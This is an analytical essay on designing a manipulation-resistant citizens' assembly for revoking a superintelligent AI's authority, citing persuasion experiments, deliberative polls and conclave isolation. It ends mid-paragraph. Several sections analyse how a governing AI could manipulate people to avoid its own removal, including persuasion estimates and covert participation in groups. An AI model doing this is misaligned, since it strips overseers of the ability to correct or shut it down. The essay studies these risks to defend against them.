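# Designing a manipulation-resistant deliberative test for revoking a superintelligence's authority

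## What a test for revoking a superintelligence's authority has to decide

A deliberative test for revocation determines whether people who want to take binding power back from a superintelligent AI have changed their minds after real thought or are giving in to an impulse they once agreed to resist. A superintelligent AI is one whose abilities far exceed those of any person or institution across most of the work of governing. No government has granted such a system binding authority, and nobody appears to have published a design for the whole test, let alone tried one. The test's components are more familiar. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls have a long record on ordinary political questions, and philosophers have long debated where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Predictions about how these components would work together when a superintelligence has a stake in the outcome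 must rest mostly on reasoning.

### The grant and the precommitment

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this kind of grant "bounded superintelligent authority". The AI has a defined role within a system with several levels of government. A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or verifying that states comply with a treaty. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not expressly delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role through constitutional override mechanisms, and they must periodically reauthorise the arrangement. Rost analyses the arrangement without claiming that anyone could or should build it, and finds structural failures in it.

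The specification excludes world government and any AI that replaces democratic self-government. It also assumes minimal alignment, meaning the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate and does not pursue goals of its own. Rost notes that the governance question is moot if engineers cannot achieve this.

In addition to these conditions, there is a precommitment, an earlier agreement that restricts what people may decide later. People make one because they expect to be tempted, as when gamblers ask a casino to turn them away. Suppose that an AI of Rost's kind verifies compliance with a weapons treaty and can order closures that bind the states that signed. The founders foresaw that its orders would eventually hurt somebody, and that a bad winter or a demagogue could create a majority for abolishing it just when the treaty mattered most. They therefore agreed that people may revoke the AI's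 authority, meaning withdraw it by a recognised human decision, but only after a considered change of mind. Some years later, the AI orders the closure of laboratories in a dozen countries, and sixty per cent of the public favour revocation in surveys.

Whether the sixty per cent should prevail depends on what kind of wish they are expressing. A precommitment that any majority could undo would bind nobody, but one that no majority could ever undo would turn a limited delegation into permanent rule and make the override meaningless. Periodic reauthorisation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people may want the power back between renewal dates, and a renewal vote is open to the same influences as any other.

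The test has to distinguish temptation, the passing wish to revoke that the founders had in mind, from a genuine change of mind, which is a wish to revoke that survives information, argument and time and that nobody produced by manipulation. A one-day survey cannot separate the two, because they differ in where they came from and in what becomes of them later. The deciders have to tell them apart while the AI whose authority is under review may be far more persuasive than any of them.

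### From lottery to verdict

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, chosen by lottery, that hears evidence, deliberates and gives a verdict. Organisers usually adjust the lottery, known as sortition, so that the group resembles the population. Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, written on behalf of the OECD, sets out how to run an assembly well. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had already studied close to 300 such processes.

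The organisers first phrase the task as a neutral question in plain language. They draw a random sample, then select a group from it that broadly matches the census and sometimes also the spread of opinion on the issue. Payment and childcare help people attend who otherwise could not. The OECD divides the work that follows into learning, deliberation, recommendations and a response from the public authority. Members first hear and question experts and advocates, some of whom they choose themselves. They then weigh the evidence in small groups and as a full group, with trained facilitators, and draft recommendations in their own words. Chwalisz recommends at least four full days in person, with time for reflection between meetings. A team at arm's length from the commissioning authority runs the process and makes the final decisions on procedure. Members' privacy protects them from bribery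 and lobbying.

The last phase is poorly suited to a revocation. Chwalisz selected processes for study by requiring only that decision makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them, and a reasoned refusal counts as a response. When an assembly tests a precommitment, its decision has to be binding. Otherwise another body decides whether the change of mind was real, and that body faces the same problem of influence.

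A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they are briefed and deliberate. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Participants answer a questionnaire before they see any material from the project. They then receive briefing papers that an advisory committee of people with opposing views has checked for balance. The organisers randomly assign them to small groups led by moderators, and each group agrees on questions for panels of competing experts. Everyone then answers the original questionnaire again, confidentially. Unlike an assembly, the poll does not seek consensus or take a show of hands, which reduces the pressure to conform. If there is enough money, a control group answers the same questions at the same times without deliberating, so that researchers can distinguish the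 effect of the event from a national shift in opinion.

America in One Room, a poll reported by Fishkin and colleagues, shows how far opinion can move. In September 2019 it brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend and compared them with a control group of 844. The participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about thirteen. Republican support for cutting the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the United States fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The control group hardly changed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that applied the same method to regulating AI systems, with 202 participants from across the country and another 52 from Colorado.

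Shifts of that size suggest that the opinions people brought to Dallas were not well settled. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) tested whether the new opinions lasted by surveying the same people again. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the average score on immigration had dropped from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was 4.01. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to disappear, although effects on voting remained. Fishkin and colleagues do not think this damages the method. They argue that a poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and they expect opinions to revert once memories fade and old news habits return.

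That answer is good enough for advice to a legislature. It works less well for a revocation, because a genuine change of mind has to last, and a verdict that its own members would reject the following summer looks rather like the temptation the founders feared. But the later opinion is not necessarily better. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter election campaign, and some of the reversion may reflect one-sided messages rather than second thoughts. Persistence is evidence that a judgement is considered, but it has to be interpreted in light of what people heard in the meantime.

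It is also unclear whose judgement the verdict expresses. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the considered judgement in a deliberative poll is hypothetical, because it is what the public would think if it had the chance to deliberate, and most of the public has had no such chance. They also hold that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it. On that view, an assembly can only produce a decision that humanity has agreed to recognise, not discover that humanity has already decided to revoke. The precommitment would therefore have to name the procedure before anyone knows which side it will favour.

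### Persuasion and manipulation

Some forms of influence by the AI would not spoil a verdict. If the AI shows, with documents that others can check, that its removal would let three states restart their weapons programmes, and people change their minds on reflection, they have learned something. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation, in their account, bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They say manipulation always involves harm in the process, but harm in the outcome occurs only if it works and leaves the person worse off.

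For a revocation test, a useful definition of manipulation is influence that changes a person's judgement by means the person would reject if they understood them. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) proposes a similar definition, under which a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. If the AI flatters an assembly into the verdict that careful thought would have produced, it has manipulated the members by the first definition but not by Tarsney's, which considers only where the statement leads. Their verdict is weak evidence, because the flattery might have worked equally well for the opposite answer.

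Secrecy is not a reliable test for telling the two apart, because people can know how they are being manipulated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a definition that experts often use, in which manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) offers the counterexample of the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and deliberately hard to leave. It manipulates its customers even though they often know exactly what is happening to them. Disclosing on a briefing paper that the AI wrote it would therefore not settle whether the paper manipulates its readers. A precommitment also makes leaving hard on purpose, but it differs from the roach motel because people chose the obstacle knowingly, for reasons they could state, and a real exit remains.

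Measuring manipulation is harder than defining it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which a language model with a covert goal discussed public policy, finance or health with them. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy", because honest and manipulative cues may both have contributed to it. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. An auditor who counts manipulative cues in a transcript may therefore misjudge their effect, and measuring changes in opinion would not show what caused them.

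Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, take deliberative polls as the standard of legitimate influence because, they argue, participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six language models, most of them about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls (65 proposals in all). The average opinion shifts after these policy conversations correlated positively with the shifts after deliberation, but partisan gaps narrowed only in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar outcomes do not show that the same mechanism produced them. This caution matters more with a superintelligence, which could predict how deliberators' opinions usually shift and steer people in the same direction.

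An AI that seeks power for itself is the most natural suspect, but the minimally aligned AI in Rost's specification also has a motive to manipulate the verdict. If it sincerely tries to enforce the weapons treaty and expects a war without the treaty, preventing revocation looks like part of its job. Its good intentions would not make a manipulated verdict legitimate, because the constitution reserves the decision for people, and manipulation takes it from them even when the AI is right about the war.

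States that the treaty restrains, or the developers of a competing AI, also have reason to manipulate the public into wanting revocation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses political and malicious actors who use AI to influence people, and the possibility that AI systems could manipulate people to evade oversight. A procedure that silenced the authority under review but let its rivals campaign freely would still distort the public's judgment, this time in favor of revocation.

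### Two errors and the worth of a verdict

The test can fail by withdrawing the authority when there was no genuine change of mind (a false revocation) or by keeping it in place when there was one (a false retention). Manipulation by rivals makes false revocation more likely, and manipulation by the AI makes false retention more likely.

How much a verdict tells us depends on how often each error occurs and on how common genuine changes of mind are to begin with. Nobody has measured these quantities for a revocation, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that before the test the probability of a genuine change of mind is 0.3. If the change is genuine, the test gives the verdict "revoke" with probability 0.9. If it is temptation, under which the arithmetic also counts wishes that rivals have manufactured, the test still gives that verdict with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000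 such cases:

| | Verdict "revoke" | Verdict "retain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine change of mind | 270 | 30 (false retention) | 300 |
| Temptation | 140 (false revocation) | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a "revoke" verdict reflects a genuine change of mind:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

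About one in three "revoke" verdicts is a mistake, even though the test detects nine out of ten genuine changes. Temptations outnumber genuine changes, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false revocations. "Retain" verdicts are more reliable on these numbers, since only 30 of the 590 are wrong, about 5 per cent.

Detecting genuine changes more reliably would add little to the reliability of a "revoke" verdict. Raising the detection rate from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the probability that the verdict is correct only from 0.66 to 0.68, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.05 increases it to 0.89. But a stricter test will usually miss more genuine changes as well, and an AI that wants to keep its authority would recommend a stricter test.

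Manipulation changes the test's error rates. If the AI talks some assemblies out of a genuine change of mind, so that the probability of detecting one falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then the probability that a "revoke" verdict reflects a genuine change is only 0.52, and the probability that a "retain" verdict conceals one rises from 0.05 to 0.21. If the AI can obtain any verdict it likes, regardless of what people think, the verdict is equally likely whether or not they have changed their minds, and the probability of a genuine change stays at 0.3, where it was before anyone met. Worse, the deciders would not know which of these situations they were in, because a change of mind cannot be checked independently, as a medical test can be checked against a later biopsy.

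Whether 0.66 is enough to act on depends on how bad each error would be. If they are equally bad, any probability above one half favours revocation. If a false revocation is twice as bad as a false retention, the threshold is two thirds, and 0.66 falls just short. People will disagree about the ratio. A false revocation might leave the weapons treaty without an enforcer. A false retention keeps people under a power they have rejected and gives the AI more time to entrench itself.

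### Deciding and obeying

Even a perfect test would only establish what people have decided, not make the AI obey. Rost stresses that an override on paper is not enough if people can't use it in practice, and gives the Roman dictatorship as an example. Rome gave a dictator full authority in an emergency, but limited his term to six months and required him to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the institution's success to conditions outside the legal text: a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he faced consequences if he refused. All of these conditions might be absent for a superintelligence.

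Corrigibility is computer scientists' term for a system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Whether engineers can secure it in a system able to resist is an open question, but a deliberative test has to assume that the AI is corrigible. This assumption makes the test more exposed to manipulation, because an AI that will carry out any recognised decision, but expects its own removal to be disastrous, can prevent that removal only by influencing the people who decide.

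## How persuasive AI systems are, and what that implies for a stronger one

Researchers have measured how much current AI systems change people's minds, though nobody can yet test how well a superintelligence would influence the people who decide its future. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with plans registered before data collection. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

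### AI systems against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched each person with an AI system or a human who argued for the proposal, or with an AI system that chatted about something non-political. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. Afterward, participants rated the proposal again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in ratings, in percentage points, between the persuasive conversations and the non-political chats.

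| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
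| Professional canvassers | 19 | Proposals sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool then let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

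The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation with a canvasser or with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead was therefore 14.7 pence, though Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, quotes a lead of 10.8 from an earlier version of the paper.

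### The number of claims and their accuracy

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

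Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of checkable factual claims. The AI made about 37 of them per conversation when it wrote freely and about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the limit also changed the length and timing of the messages, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the claims.

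The researchers also leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. The difference matters for a revocation because someone who has found a decisive argument has learned something, while someone impressed by the number of claims might well reject the method if they noticed it. Influence that people would reject if they noticed how it worked is manipulation under the definition used here.

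Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Earlier experiments suggest that checking the AI's facts would achieve less than one might hope. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Instructing the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive. The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Yet a model told to use invented information did not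 become more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the models persuade. A superintelligence that stated only truths could still choose which ones to present, and present a great many, without giving a fact-checker anything to correct.

The *Levers* experiments also found that talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. Much of the effect therefore depends on the model being able to respond to the listener.

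### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, the team that had tested the debaters contacted its participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers after about four and a half months.

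This fading is a reason to space revocation votes well apart, but it doesn't show that the original influence was illegitimate. The follow-up to America in One Room found that opinions people form over a weekend of balanced deliberation also fade. A governing AI is also unlikely to stop at one conversation. If it can talk to people every week, it matters whether the effects accumulate, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

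### Persuading people to act

A verdict on revocation is an action, and people's opinions don't reliably predict what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used AI models to ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

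The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased it by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who did.

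For a revocation test, this means that an AI could affect the outcome without changing anyone's mind. It could encourage its existing supporters to accept invitations to serve on an assembly, or to campaign outside one. Its rivals could mobilise the other side in the same way. Slowing the AI's messages might do little to prevent this, since people's willingness to act doesn't seem to depend on how many facts the AI can fit into a conversation. However, signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and we can't tell from these experiments whether a conversation could move people to do something more demanding.

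### A worked example

The effect on people who start out opposed is the most relevant to a majority that wants revocation. In the debater and tournament experiments, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI. For the groups of human persuaders, the figure was between 24 and 34 per cent.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the public want to revoke the authority of the AI that enforces the weapons treaty. Each of them has one conversation with it, 48 per cent of them switch sides, and nobody moves the other way. Support for revocation becomes:

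0.60 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.312

Support for revocation falls from a clear majority to about 31 per cent in an afternoon. Human persuaders change fewer minds, but the same conversations with them would still reduce support to between 40 and 46 per cent, which is no longer a majority. Any unopposed advocate is therefore dangerous to a verdict, and the AI is a more persuasive one.

An assembly might not move by the same amount. Participants in the experiments heard one side from a stranger, on proposals chosen because debaters expected to argue them well. The 48 per cent also includes some people who would have switched sides after an unrelated conversation, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. Assembly members spend days on one subject, hear advocates who disagree, and can look things up between meetings. More knowledge seems to help a little, since the AI's lead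 over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Members would also know that they were listening to an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The estimate could also be too low. A superintelligence would have more than 14 minutes, and many people might already trust it after years of competent government. Members who have changed their minds can also persuade other members in the small-group discussions, which no participant in these experiments could do.

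### Influence inside a group

The most important question for an assembly is whether deliberation weakens or spreads an AI's influence. No published experiment appears to have placed an AI advocate in a deliberating group and measured whether it changed the group's verdict. The closest evidence comes from groups where the AI had another role.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget among charities. Each group had five minutes to talk, in some cases with an AI facilitator. The researchers did not tell the AI to favour any charity, but it moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI affected the result. They also said the AI made discussions more inclusive, although the researchers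 found no improvement in how equally people took part. The analysis of the charities' shares was exploratory, so the exact figure needs replication before anyone relies on it. The results still suggest that an assembly shouldn't treat its members' satisfaction with an AI facilitator as evidence that the facilitator is neutral.

An AI could also take part without anyone knowing. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI teammates in online groups of three that worked on tasks such as an ethical dilemma. The 786 participants labelled 32 per cent of the AI teammates and 28 per cent of the humans as AI, so they did no better than chance. A computer analysis of the same conversations distinguished the two with high accuracy. An assembly that meets in person removes this danger, but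 the public discussion before it takes place mostly online.

Groups can also adopt an AI's way of describing a problem. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups develop a shared description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. When AI agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61 per cent of the words in the final shared vocabulary. People at first resisted expressions from partners they thought were AI, but adopted them as they became normal in the group. People have little at stake in describing a shape and may hold on to their political views more firmly. But the words an assembly uses for a revocation could matter a great deal, for instance if everyone comes to call it "dismantling the treaty".

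Small effects can also grow as people influence one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a simulated network in which 60 per cent of users communicate through a slightly biased AI. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and real people may be more stubborn than the model assumes.

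### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The measurements cover short text conversations between paid participants and AI systems available by spring 2026. Any prediction about a superintelligence has to extrapolate from these to a far more capable speaker, years of contact instead of minutes, and a decision with much higher stakes than a survey answer. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how much more persuasive AI systems can become.

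One reason to expect a ceiling is that people have limited attention. In the *Levers* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long, fact-heavy political conversations without being paid. In the debater experiments, roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with an increase of about four points. If that pattern continued, the next four points would require more than 100 claims in a quarter of an hour, which few listeners could follow, however attentive.

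Bigger models have also brought only gradual gains. *Levers* estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. These figures are weak evidence of a limit, because two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points after different training. *Levers* also estimates that combining the most persuasive conditions tested would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Those estimates reflect the methods of 2025, and a superintelligence might have better ones. An article from Bocconi University describes an apparent ceiling for single messages, where small models already match humans, but adds that conversation and personal tailoring could shift it.

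People's existing views, and the differences between people, may also limit persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post written in a day, argues that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel, just as a brilliant chess program loses to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. The post also compares minds to two computers that show the same picture but run different operating systems, so an attack that works on one fails on the other. An AI that sees only what people type may know too little about what is going on inside them to persuade them. The post adds that history's most persuasive leaders owed much to their circumstances, and that the same speeches might have failed elsewhere.

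Personal information about listeners has so far made AI systems only slightly more persuasive. In *Levers*, giving it to the models added less than half a point on average. This may be because the same arguments work on most people, in which case a superintelligence would gain little from knowing each assembly member well. Or current models may be bad at using such information. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

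The case against a ceiling on persuasion starts from the fact that most possible ways of influencing people are unexplored. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult's ability to convince a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult understands the child's motives better than the child does, and can build up trust long before using it. The comparison is suggestive, but children also defer to adults because they are dependent and inexperienced, and an assembly may be neither. It applies better to a population that has relied on an AI to govern it for a generation.

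There may also be ways to influence people that no human persuader has found. *levels of superpersuasion* mentions adversarial examples, innocent-looking inputs that cause an AI model to produce a particular output. If human brains have similar weaknesses, some sequence of words might produce a response unrelated to its meaning. Nobody has found such a sequence, and the piece doubts that complete control of behaviour is possible. Wojtowicz, in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats the difficulty of persuasion as a computational problem that humans and AI systems share. That kind of difficulty no longer protects listeners once someone has done the computation.

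In the speed limit experiment, AI systems held to human speed and length were exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, so word for word their arguments were no better. The advantage measured so far comes from quantity. A superintelligence might also find better arguments, or better moments to make them, and then a limit that made the two sides equally persuasive in 2026 would no longer be enough. The petition experiments make this more plausible because they show that AI systems can already change what people do by means other than facts.

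Even sceptics allow for an AI that could plainly save its own position. *levels of superpersuasion* says it would be surprising if an AI were more persuasive than a charismatic leader who can address huge numbers of people individually. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that existing political systems would not withstand a superintelligence, partly because AI companies can already reach almost a billion people through their chat services. In an assembly of 100 members, 60 of whom favour revocation, an AI could reverse the majority by changing the minds of 11, or 18 per cent of the 60. Even the least effective group of human persuaders in the experiments persuaded 24 per cent of their opponents.

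## Isolating the assembly from AI-generated information

The most direct defence against a persuasive AI is to keep it away from the people who decide. The assembly's members would live together while they deliberate and receive no messages from the AI under review or its rivals. There seems to be no record of a citizens' assembly run this way. The nearest precedents are the conclave, in which Catholic cardinals elect a pope, and the sequestered jury, which a court cuts off from news and visitors.

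### From the lottery to the closed doors

The organisers first have to choose when isolation begins. *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), Pope John Paul II's constitution for papal elections, set a wait of 15 to 20 days between the vacancy and the election, during which cardinals talk freely. The Holy See Press Office's *Comunicazione ai giornalisti* (2025) reports that 179 cardinals met two days before the conclave and discussed what the next pope should be like, and that one speaker remarked on how many journalists were present.

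A similar wait before a revocation assembly would give the AI two or three weeks to influence each member. The organisers could shorten this period by asking a large reserve to arrange leave and childcare in advance, then drawing the final members from it on the day isolation begins. The AI would then have to influence the whole reserve, or the whole population, instead of a hundred known people, but this would be only a modest obstacle because it already talks to everybody.

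John Paul II barred cardinals from newspapers, radio and television while they elect a pope. They can manage without these because they are choosing among colleagues, but an assembly reviewing the AI that enforces a weapons treaty has to learn whether the laboratories the AI closed were dangerous and who would do its work if its authority were revoked. A committee of people with opposing views could write a briefing for members, as in a deliberative poll, and note beside each claim its source and whether an AI system produced it.

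Witnesses would appear in person, without devices, and answer members' questions. They would also declare how much they rely on the AI and whether it helped prepare their testimony. Staff need similar scrutiny, because any interpreter or facilitator could pass on a message. At a conclave, the doctors, cooks and cleaners all need prior approval and swear an oath of secrecy.

The last step is to control contact with the outside. In a papal conclave, electors may not write, telephone or receive messages except for grave and urgent reasons, which a small committee of cardinals has to confirm. An assembly would need the same exception for family emergencies, perhaps with an official who relays only the bare facts. The Vatican rules also let a cardinal who leaves because of illness return and vote. An assembly should not copy this rule, because a member could hear anything while away. A reserve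 member who has lived under the same restrictions could replace anyone who leaves.

The rule that the electors cannot change any substantial part of the procedure, even unanimously, is also worth copying. Under it, assembly members could not lift the isolation even if the AI had convinced them before they arrived that it was excessive.

Isolation makes service more demanding. Members of an ordinary assembly go home between meetings, but isolated members would have to stay in the residence and might be away for weeks. The Church obliges cardinals to attend a conclave, but people who win a civic lottery can usually decline, and carers, parents and the self-employed would decline most often. Adjusting the lottery can correct for age or occupation, but not for every difference between people who can leave home for a month and people who can't.

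### How well isolation holds

The 2025 conclave shows how much effort isolation takes, even for two days. *Vatican to deactivate mobile phone signal ahead of secret meeting* (Braithwaite, Danaher and Lamb) describes plans to cut the mobile signal an hour and a half before the cardinals' procession and to keep support staff overnight, out of contact with their families. *Conclave, Santa Marta rooms assigned by lot to the 133 cardinals* (Cottone) also describes signal jammers, window films against drones and laser spying, searches for hidden microphones, and temporary partitions in the cardinals' residence.

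Accounts differ on whether the cardinals had to give up their phones. Braithwaite and colleagues report that they did, while Ara's *Digits and Andromynas* reports that the Vatican only invited them to leave their devices in their rooms and did not search them. McElwee (2026), in *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo*, cites a book by two Vatican correspondents which says that security officials detected an active mobile connection in the Sistine Chapel, despite the jamming, as the cardinals prepared for their first vote. An older cardinal then found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. The book does not suggest that he had any motive.

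Detection succeeded after trust had failed, which is mildly encouraging. But the man made an honest mistake with an ordinary phone, and nobody knows how many devices officials miss. A superintelligence might also run the telephone network or have designed the detectors, so an assembly would need equipment that people built, operate and can inspect without the AI's help.

The same book gives vote totals that came from cardinals who had sworn not to reveal them. Such leaks matter less for a revocation, where the main danger is influence coming in. The totals are more useful as evidence of when electors form their preferences. The future pope already had between 20 and 30 votes on the first ballot, only hours after isolation began, so many electors must have arrived with a preference.

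Courts have faced the same problem. In *Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction after a trial surrounded by sensational press coverage. The jurors had gone home each evening until their final deliberations, when the trial court sequestered them. Unlike conclaves, courts can also dismiss possible jurors who have made up their minds before the trial, or move the case to a place where fewer people have heard of it. Moving a revocation would not help, because a governing superintelligence would already have reached every possible location.

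Conclaves and sequestered juries show that institutions can cut off most outside contact for a limited time, at considerable cost. Neither precedent proves that isolation leads to better decisions. Nobody can check whether the cardinals chose the right pope, and courts tend to sequester juries in their most publicised cases, so comparing those verdicts with others would be misleading.

### Four strengths of isolation

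An assembly doesn't have to choose between total isolation and none. The organisers could set it at any of four strengths:

| Strength | What reaches members | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI material | Only what people have written or said | The AI cannot address members | The AI cannot correct false claims about itself |
| Material filtered by people | AI statements that a committee has checked and selected | Members hear its case without talking to it | The committee becomes the target |
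| Material limited in length and speed | Direct answers at a human pace | The AI cannot overwhelm members with claims | Better arguments or timing would still work |
| Free access with a warning | Anything the AI wants to tell them | Members can question it fully | Much of the influence remains |

Filtering removes the advantage an AI gets from responding to each listener. A committee can also remove flattery, threats and false statements, but it has no clear rule for which true statements to let through. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. If an AI submits forty accurate points in its favour and the committee cuts them to ten, both have selected which facts the assembly sees. The committee could publish the full submission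 after the verdict so that outsiders can judge whether the cuts were fair.

Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but assembly members who heard the AI without an equally capable opponent would still hear only one side.

The evidence for warnings is more recent. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which Americans talked with an AI model that tried to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The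 model argued against each person's initial position, or in a random direction if the person started near the middle.

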